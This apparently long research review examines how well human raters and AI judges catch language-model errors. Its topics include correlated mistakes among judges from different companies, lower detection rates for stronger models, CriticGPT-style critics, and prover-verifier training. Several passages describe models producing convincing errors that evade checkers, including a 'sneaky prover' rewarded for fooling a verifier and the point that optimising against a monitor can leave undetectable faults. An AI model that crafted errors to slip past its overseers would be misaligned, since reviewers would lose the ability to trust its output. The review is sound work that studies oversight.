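The last column shows the error rate a careful developer might report. Tests before training showed that the evaluator catches 70 percent of errors, so the developer divides the measured rate by 0.7. This correction is accurate only if the two checkers' misses are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the corrected rate is still half the true rate.

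Two raters' misses can easily be this strongly correlated even if the raters never talk to each other. The rater in the earlier example caught 90 percent of conspicuous errors and 20 percent of subtle ones. Suppose two such raters separately check the same 200 conspicuous errors and 100 subtle ones. Each misses 100 errors, and on average both miss 66 of the same ones, twice the 33 expected if their misses were independent. The correlation is 0.49, and it comes entirely from both raters finding the same type of error hard.

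### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs agreed on 60 percent of such questions, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed on 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent at random.

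Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

This measure differs from the ρ in the formula because it excludes every question that either model got right. Some of the agreement may also arise because one wrong option is more tempting than the others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, often because it was attractive. Evaluations still need to catch these tempting wrong answers. In that study, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

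Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had missed. So an AI judge can overstate a weak model's ability and then understate its progress as it improves.

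Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA. It starts with how often two models would give the same answer, using the probability that each assigns to every option. It then allows for the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

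A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more alike.

In the study, nine AI judges marked 39 models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, which explains part of this. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, with 51 percent correct against 41 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

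These results don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. Goel and colleagues say that a causal test would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

### Judges from different companies

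Studies from 2026 suggest that choosing a judge from another company often does little to remedy shared blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. The three judges were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

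A correlation of this size matters most when errors are rare. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 8 percent of pairs. By the formula, they would both be wrong on 0.64 percent of pairs if their errors were independent, but on 4.8 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which is more than seven times as many. Hossain and colleagues measured a 7.7-fold increase.

With three of Google's Gemini models included, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 within the Gemini family. The correlation between these models and five small open-weight models was only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66 percent of the time. A useful second checker has to be accurate as well as different, since even a coin toss would be uncorrelated with any judge.

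Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Pairs of judges from the same model family were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

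Whether two judges come from the same model family matters more on some tasks than on others. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. A developer therefore has to measure how much two judges' errors overlap on their own task, which requires some examples with trustworthy answers.

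People may be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth four to six independent votes on the same tasks. However, the answer key was the majority verdict of 100 annotators, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct. The estimate may therefore overstate how independent people are.

Faulty answer keys can have the opposite effect on accurate AI judges, by making their correct answers count as shared errors. Suppose 3 percent of a benchmark's labels are wrong and each judge makes a real mistake on 5 percent of pairs, independently of the others. Each judge would appear to be wrong about 8 percent of the time, and the apparent errors of any two judges would have a correlation of 0.33. A small share of bad labels could account for much of the correlation between the best judges' errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared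 errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge. The possible causes it lists include shared training, disagreement among human raters, and unstated grading conventions, but its data can't separate them.

Planting errors avoids most of this problem because the researchers know where the errors are. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, inserted mistakes into scientific papers and tested six language models in a reviewing system. The best model, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6 percent of the mistakes, and the six together caught 83.3 percent. Judging by the models' separate detection rates, fewer than 1 percent of the mistakes would have escaped all six if their misses had been independent, but 16.7 percent did.

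### Fewer errors found in mathematics papers

Shared blind spots may partly explain a recent drop in the errors found in mathematics papers. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes the drop in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and colleagues at MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. The model then searched for counterexamples, cases in which a theorem is false. The procedure also included verifying each counterexample and classifying it by severity. The counts below follow from Gehrunger's percentages.

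| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (35.7%) | 83 (60.6%) |
| Wording that is literally false but clear in intent | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 200 (30.5%) | 22 (16.1%) |
| Major error in a central claim | 39 (5.95%) | 2 (1.46%) |
| Total papers | 656 | 137 |

The drop in major errors is based on only two recent papers. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, a drop this large would happen by chance about one time in 50. The drop in minor errors involves more papers and is much less likely to be chance. But the post doesn't explain how the team chose the papers, so the two groups might differ in subject or in how easy their theorems are to test.

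Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed the errors it found, as colleagues have told him they do. If so, those papers have improved, but perhaps by less than the counts suggest, because the authors' tools and GPT-6.1 Sol may miss the same errors. The authors would then have removed mainly the errors that the later search could find.

Suppose the search catches half of all major errors in the older papers, so about 12 percent of them contain one. If errors of every kind became rarer at the same rate, the true figure would now be about 3 percent. If authors removed only errors that the search can find, the 6 percent with errors it misses would remain, and the true figure would be about 7.5 percent. In both cases, the search would find errors in 1.5 percent of papers.

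Gehrunger also suggests that a model may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that an AI helped to write, and more than a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged using AI. If the model does have more trouble with these, hidden errors could have become more common while visible ones became rarer, which would be migration. The counts can't distinguish this from the other explanations.

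A search for counterexamples also misses wrong proofs of true theorems, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. No improvement in the model would change this. An author who relied on this check alone could post a paper with a serious gap in its proof, and the check would find nothing wrong.

To decide between these explanations, experts could read a random sample of papers from both periods, including those in which the search found no errors. They shouldn't know when a paper appeared or what the search found, and they should check the proofs as well as the theorems. If their count of major errors also fell by about three quarters, the papers improved that much. If it fell much less, authors had mostly removed the errors that AI tools can detect.

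Researchers could separately test the suggestion about AI-written arguments by planting similar false claims in human-written and AI-assisted papers. If the search found fewer of the planted claims in the AI-assisted papers, part of the recent drop would come from errors becoming harder to detect.

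## Whether more capable models make less detectable errors

Gehrunger's suggestion about AI-written arguments is one case of a broader claim that mistakes become harder to catch as models become more capable. That claim involves three questions that can have different answers: whether more capable models make fewer errors, whether reviewers catch a smaller share of those errors, and whether they miss more errors in total.

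Suppose an older and a newer model answer the same 1,000 questions, and reviewers approve every correct answer. The table shows two possible outcomes for the newer model.

| | Errors | Detection rate | Undetected errors | Approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 300 | 80% | 60 | 7.9% |
| Newer model, first outcome | 100 | 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| Newer model, second outcome | 100 | 30% | 70 | 7.2% |

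In both outcomes the newer model makes fewer errors and reviewers catch a smaller share of them, but more errors get past the reviewers only in the second. This happens only if the share they miss grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. Errors fell to a third here, so reviewers would have to miss more than 60 percent of them, up from 20 percent. If the newer model made fewer than 60 errors in total, the number of undetected errors couldn't rise.

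Even in the second outcome, an approved answer is slightly more likely to be right than before, because the newer model gives so many more correct answers.

### AI checkers on a fixed set of problems

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied the detection rate with AI models as the checkers. It used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o. Each model wrote solutions and judged the solutions from all the models. The test had 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 problems in reasoning about text. A judging model received the problem and one solution but not the answer key, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

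A strong model fails mostly on hard problems, so comparing all its errors with all of a weak model's would mix the effect of model strength with the effect of problem difficulty. The researchers therefore compared wrong solutions only on problems that every model got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. They took one wrong solution per model for each problem, so that problems a model failed often didn't dominate its score.

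On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17 percent of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Nearly every judge showed a similar decline in all three subjects. The decline persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, added a judge with 235 billion parameters, or let judges reason at length before deciding. Judges accepted correct solutions only slightly more often when a stronger model wrote them.

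In one problem, two people each pick one of the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36, or 13/18. Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly, but then added in the case it had just labeled as odd and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but the rest of its solution was consistent and led to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that solution, although it had solved the problem correctly when judging Llama's attempt.

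To see whether this was typical, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for surface errors, which they defined as self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. Wrong solutions from stronger models contained surface errors less often.

People may have the same difficulty. GPT-4o's error was an omission, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest flaw for both people and AI judges to detect in chains of reasoning. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented fact in the text, but they have to notice for themselves that a case is missing.

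The drop from 68 to 17 percent may overstate how much harder the stronger model's errors are to detect. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes. Faulty answer keys could also contribute, because a stronger model is more likely to give a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

Taken at face value, the results mean that the judge missed 32 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and 83 percent of Qwen3-32B's. If those rates applied to all of both models' errors, Qwen3-32B would have to make less than about 39 percent as many errors as Llama 3.1 8B for the judge to miss fewer in total.

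Zhou, Xu and colleagues also measured how accurate the answers were after filtering. They compared two Gemma 2 models on 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, with GPT-4o as the judge. The larger model's answers were correct 10.3 percentage points more often than the smaller model's, but the lead shrank to 2.5 points among the answers that GPT-4o accepted. Across the full sets of problems, filtering typically closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model, so the stronger model's accepted answers were usually still more accurate. As the second outcome in the table shows, higher accuracy among accepted answers doesn't settle whether the number of undetected errors fell.

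### Wrong answers instead of no answers

The best-known study with human reviewers, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), covers older models. It tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, up to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The tasks were adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming large cities near a given place, answering science questions and transforming information, such as rearranging a conference schedule.

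Each answer was classed as correct, incorrect or avoidant, with avoidant covering responses such as refusals and text that didn't address the question. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but wrong answers also replaced much of the avoidance. Where early models often produced text that nobody could mistake for an answer, later ones gave a plausible answer that was wrong.

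Whether a more capable model makes fewer errors depends on whether unanswered questions count as errors. Suppose a model goes from 20 correct answers, 60 avoidant and 20 wrong to 50 correct, 5 avoidant and 45 wrong. Its errors fall from 80 to 50 if avoidant answers count, but rise from 20 to 45 if only wrong answers do.

The study included nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models. Both models in each pair had the same initial training, and one was then trained further. The further-trained models avoided answering much less often and gave wrong answers much more often. The further-trained BLOOM models learned from example tasks without human feedback, so RLHF is not the only kind of training associated with this change. Among models without further training, larger ones also gave more wrong answers.

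The researchers then asked people recruited online to judge whether models' answers were correct. The participants often accepted wrong answers. The researchers considered supervision safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where participants accepted few wrong answers. Both are simple to check. People recognised which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more answers to them. Most participants were not experts. The main analysis groups their mistakes by question difficulty rather than by model, so it shows that people miss many errors, but not that they miss a larger share of a stronger model's errors.

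Models have changed a lot since the study, which excluded those that use outside tools or sophisticated reasoning methods. A current assistant can, for example, run a program to add two 100-digit numbers. In an informal follow-up, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar failures in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These examples show that the problems persisted in late 2024, but not whether they had become rarer.

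### Doctors and newer models

Much of the recent evidence about people comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from summer 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases for half of the doctors. That group's diagnostic score averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

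A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested 72 doctors with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers again inserted errors in three of six cases. Doctors who saw warnings about the advice's reliability scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice. Neither trial can show whether a newer model's own mistakes are harder to catch, because people wrote or chose the errors in both.

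Errors that arise naturally also get past clinicians. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used such a system in 2024. A panel of doctors found harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record. In another 118 cases, the tool fully removed a risk in the clinician's first notes.

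Specialists seem to have been better at detecting errors in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a trial of Google's medical system AMIE. General cardiologists reported clinically significant made-up information in 6.5 percent of AMIE's responses. They usually identified such errors, and assessments made with AMIE's help contained fewer errors overall. However, the cardiologists may have overlooked some made-up information, so the true rate could be higher than 6.5 percent.

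*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent models make doctors more likely to accept wrong advice, but found no studies that tested this directly. Wrong advice can mislead doctors even without fluent text. In one experiment the review describes, radiologists saw only a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

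Nobody appears to have measured how well doctors or lawyers catch the natural errors of two successive models on the same cases. In programming, METR's comparison of successive models comes closest, but its results were mixed.

### Better checkers and models that admit doubt

Checkers can improve along with the models they check. AI code reviewers caught 47.7 percent of known bugs in February 2026 and 71.9 percent in July, according to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). But in *PROBE* (2026), when models had to search a whole project, the best of ten found only 20.8 percent of the bugs that maintainers had fixed.

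But a better checker does not always help. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that models good at solving problems were generally also better at judging solutions, and on problems of medium difficulty the relationship was nearly linear. On hard mathematics problems, the average of a judge's accuracy on right and wrong solutions levelled off at about 65 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o also made little difference when a strong model had written the solutions. These judges are all older than the code reviewers of 2026, so that limit may have risen since.

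Stronger models could also make their errors easier to catch by flagging uncertainty. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found some progress on this: when later models avoided a question, they more often gave an explicit "I don't know". But the models didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, so avoidance was a poor guide to where they would fail. Developers can train models to decline more selectively. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained one that declined mostly questions it would have got wrong.

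Expressions of confidence help only if they differ between right and wrong answers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested this on a language model that runs on users' own devices. The researchers trained classifiers on 15 features visible to users, including length, hedging and the model's stated confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer, the classifiers picked the right one only 55 to 57 percent of the time. Models small enough to run on a personal device, and not only the most capable ones, can therefore make errors with few visible warning signs.

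### Hard tasks mistaken for subtle errors

A model that answers easy questions reliably makes most of its errors on hard ones, where reviewers also struggle. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that the models answered almost every question correctly. Their errors were mostly on questions that needed probability calculations or involved changing scientific knowledge, and models from different families made identical errors on the hardest questions.

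A shift in errors toward harder questions can lower the detection rate even if errors at each level of difficulty are as easy to catch as before. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of errors on easy questions and 50 percent on hard ones. A weaker model makes 100 errors of each kind, and reviewers catch 140 of the 200, or 70 percent. A stronger model makes 10 errors on easy questions and 80 on hard ones, and reviewers catch 49 of the 90, or 54 percent. The number of undetected errors falls from 60 to 41, but someone who saw only the two percentages might conclude that the stronger model writes more convincing mistakes.

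Zhou, Xu and colleagues compared models on the same problems, so difficulty can't easily explain the decline they found. Most of their judges also rejected wrong solutions about as often on hard problems as on easy ones. The two exceptions, judges that reasoned at length, caught more errors on easier problems. A comparison that ignores difficulty could be misleading for judges like these, and perhaps for human experts.

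The problem is worse outside experiments, because people give stronger models harder work. A programmer who once asked for a single function may now ask for a whole application. If more bugs escape review, the reason may be the size of the job rather than the model's capability.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To compare how detectable two models' errors are, researchers should have both models attempt the same tasks. They can then use the tasks that both models got wrong to test whether one model's errors are harder to catch. But this subset leaves out every task that only the stronger model solved, which is its main advantage, so researchers need the full set to find out whether raters miss more of its errors overall.

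The same pool of reviewers should judge both models' answers, which should be assigned at random without revealing which model wrote them. No reviewer should judge two answers to the same question, since the first may reveal the error in the second. Reviewers should have the same time for each task, and researchers should record how long the answers are, because if a stronger model writes twice as much, reviewers have half as much time to check each claim.

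Reviewers may also become less watchful when they rarely see an error, as people do when searching luggage for weapons. Showing them equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each model would remove this effect and isolate how convincing the errors are. But a stronger model's errors are rarer in actual use, so a second test should keep the natural proportions.

Researchers should grade how serious each error is before they learn whether a reviewer caught it. The cardiologists who checked AMIE often rated the details it made up as mild errors, for example when it had assumed a patient's sex. Counting such an error the same as a dangerous prescription could be misleading. If undetected errors fell from 60 to 50 while the dangerous ones among them rose from 5 to 10, the newer model might be riskier to use.

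## Helping raters with AI critics and with answers trained to be checkable

Developers can try to help raters catch more of the subtle errors by having a second model, called a critic, point out possible faults before the rater decides, or by training the first model to give answers that are easier to check. Either approach may remove subtle errors, or may only shift them to forms that raters still miss even with this help.

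The earlier formula predicts that both can happen. Suppose a critic lowers the rater's approval rate from 80 percent to 20 percent for half of the subtle errors but doesn't help with the other half. As before, the rater approves every correct answer and 10 percent of conspicuous errors, and β is 0.25. The table shows the shares of all outputs after training.

| Tasks | Critic | Wrong outputs | Subtle errors of the kind the critic misses | Wrong outputs the rater approves |
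|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% correct at the start | No | 6.7% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 70% correct at the start | Yes | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| No correct answer within reach | No | 100% | 45% | 72% |
| No correct answer within reach | Yes | 100% | 75% | 63% |

On tasks the model can mostly solve, the critic removes more than a third of the wrong outputs, and the errors it misses barely increase. On tasks the model can't solve, the errors the critic misses rise from 45 to 75 percent of outputs, although the rater still approves fewer wrong outputs than without the critic. In general, optimising a model against a monitor can leave faults that the monitor no longer detects.

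### A critic trained on inserted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic from OpenAI. The model reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer and comments on what is wrong with them. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that should open only files inside the folder `/safedir`. The function checked that the file's path began with `/safedir`, and CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder whose name starts the same way would also pass.

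OpenAI trained the critic with RLHF, so people had to judge its critiques. But a rater who overlooks a bug can't tell that a critique has overlooked it too. The researchers therefore asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, describe each one, and check that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should find. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, perhaps because raters agreed less often about which critique was better.

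CriticGPT found many more inserted bugs than contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower score mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

The inserted bugs differ from the ones models make naturally. A second test used natural bugs, but only those that a rater had already caught, so it left out the errors that raters miss. Better evidence comes from ChatGPT training data that one rater had called "flawless". CriticGPT looked for problems in these answers, and contractors reviewed the ones it criticised. In 24 percent of cases, they agreed that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor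 rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 percent got a similarly poor rating. The comparison isn't exact, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, but it suggests that a critic can help raters find some errors that two raters would miss without it.

Critics also report bugs that don't exist. A critique with more claims is more likely to identify a real bug, but also more likely to include an invented or trivial one. CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer invented bugs than ChatGPT's but many more than people's. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's own and were much more thorough than critiques people wrote alone. If raters reject enough correct answers because of invented bugs, training can make subtle errors more common, as in the earlier calculation.

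McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help, so their results can't show whether such training would shift errors again. They assume that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warn that critics may introduce consistent biases.

### Planted flaws in medical papers

Newer models can find most planted errors in some kinds of text. *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, a preprint from October 2026, tested 15 models on trial reports with planted flaws, such as a faulty method of randomly assigning patients. Geekweek reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96 percent of the flaws, and the weakest found more than half. In a 2008 study, human reviewers of the same papers found 27 percent.

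That study, Schroter, Black and colleagues' *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), tested 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each of its three test papers contained nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found about three of the major errors on average, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found at most one. Short training courses helped only slightly.

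The gap between 96 and 27 percent exaggerates the difference in ability. Nobody had asked the reviewers to list every flaw, and some may have stopped once they found a good reason to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison a little unfair because a language model won't stop looking. The models could also draw on current clinical trial guidelines, some of which were not yet in common use in 2008.

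The models might have remembered the older papers from their training data, so the researchers also planted flaws in 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The best score was 99 percent. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that two AI judges, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the models' reviews. Anthropic makes both judges and the winning model, and AI judges tend to overrate models from their own company. But these two worked from a fixed answer key, which leaves less room for favouritism.

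Both sets of papers contained the same 14 types of error, so the scores don't measure how well the models find other kinds. The models reported flaws in 14 to 29 percent of cases where nobody had planted any. Some of those flaws may have been real, since the most common report was that a paper's results didn't fully support its conclusions.

### Raters who repeat the assistant's mistakes

The models in that test worked alone. When a person makes the final decision, they have to accept the AI's good advice and reject its mistakes.

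*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, recognising unsafe plans by AI agents and detecting deception by a model. The most common answer among three raters counted as the human verdict. People working without help were right 62.5 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 percent. The people and the model often made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right on 78 percent of the questions.

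The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with short reasons but no indication of its confidence. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three suggested answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
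| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Raters' average accuracy hardly changed with help, but they corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. In the Sonnet comparison, the share of all questions that raters got right and the model got wrong fell from 12.7 percent to about 7 percent. Raters did better where the model was right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's, which offset most or all of the loss.

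AI help also made raters more likely to approve dangerous plans, though they became better at recognising safe ones. Raters judged detailed unsafe plans for AI agents correctly 89.7 percent of the time without help, 81.2 percent with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9 percent with Gemini's smaller questions.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish causal effects. They also identified the model's mistakes from its answers in a separate test, and those answers could differ from the advice raters saw. On two of the eight datasets, the models could search the web in that test but not while helping raters.

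Other results suggest that raters deferred to the assistant. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on a dataset about deception and 16 percent on one about values. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they may have found the same wrong answer attractive for the same reasons. Gemini was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about culture it filled in 96 percent of the smaller answers itself.

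A rater who adopts the assistant's mistakes is also a less independent check on it. The researchers tried to avoid this by collecting human and AI answers separately and choosing between them, mostly according to how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of dataset and method, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than the humans or the AI alone, whichever did better.

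### What helped in court files

An assistant for court staff produced better results. If a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, a ruling for the company that claims the money. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined 188 such rulings in Los Angeles and found that the court should have refused 4 percent outright. They estimate that the court's attorneys have about four minutes for each case, while the files average 55 pages.

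Their assistant checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued in time and can show it owns the debt. For each one, it gives a recommendation and highlights the supporting quotes or tables in the original files. In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster, averaged across the requirements. The assistant helped most with requirements that took a lot of searching, where it reduced errors by up to 62 percent.

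The evidence the assistant provided may explain part of the difference. A student who doubts a date can look at the highlighted line in the file, but a short argument for an answer may persuade a rater without giving them anything to check. Worledge and colleagues chose this design because earlier studies found that free-form explanations can make people rely too much on wrong advice, and that explanations people can verify reduce the problem.

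The task also suited this kind of help because the requirements were fixed in advance and much of the work was finding the right page. But deciding whether a model is lying may take difficult judgement even when the rater can see all the evidence.

Whether help raises average accuracy also depends on how often the assistant is right. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models often get wrong. With Sonnet's suggestions, people's accuracy fell 16.1 points on questions the model got wrong and rose 7.3 points on those it got right. If those changes stayed the same for other assistants, help would raise average accuracy whenever the assistant was right more than about 69 percent of the time. People would still catch fewer of the assistant's mistakes, so a gain in average accuracy, including the one in the court study, doesn't by itself show that reviewers caught more mistakes.

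### Answers written for a weaker checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make answers easier to check. They first trained a large OpenAI model on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions became longer and eventually hard to understand. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them, especially on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve. The reward came from an answer key instead of human approval, so errors can become harder to catch even when a model isn't trained on human feedback.

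Their alternative uses a large model, the *prover*, to write solutions and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, to score how convincing they are. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convincing, and the sneaky prover for solutions that are wrong and convincing.

In each round, the researchers train a verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then train the prover against it. The next round's verifier also learns from the new solutions, including wrong ones that fooled the previous verifier. The goal is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and can't be fooled by a prover of the same kind.

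Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately than in earlier rounds. By the end, its solutions were correct much more often than the starting model's and just as easy to judge. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only on correctness, a shortfall that the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

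The sneaky prover's errors became subtler during training, from several obvious mistakes in many early solutions to what might be a single flaw in later ones, such as an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem. People caught fewer of the later errors, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The shift was deliberate, since training rewarded the sneaky prover for convincing errors.

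The helpful prover earned no such reward, but it still made mistakes. People's accuracy in judging its solutions is an average over right and wrong solutions, so it doesn't show whether people caught a larger share of the wrong ones.

The verifier's size also mattered. When its training used one ten-thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, the method became unstable. When the two models were the same size, the verifier didn't become harder to fool in later rounds. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

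The method needs an answer key to identify convincing solutions that are wrong. For a research proof or a long factual answer, a developer would usually have to pay experts to identify them.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the prover's work between two models. One learns to solve problems correctly, and the other, a translator, rewrites those solutions so that a weaker verifier can check them. The paper reports stable training with no legibility tax. The translation has to be faithful as well as checkable, because a translator that repairs a mistake hides it from the verifier. ChatGPT made a similar repair when it turned the proof with a false factorisation into valid Lean code.

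## Estimating how many errors passed review

Raters miss some errors even with a critic's help. Researchers can estimate how many by rechecking a random sample of accepted outputs, planting known errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch, or comparing the errors that two reviewers found separately. Each method has its own bias, which can get worse as errors become subtler.

### Rechecking a random sample

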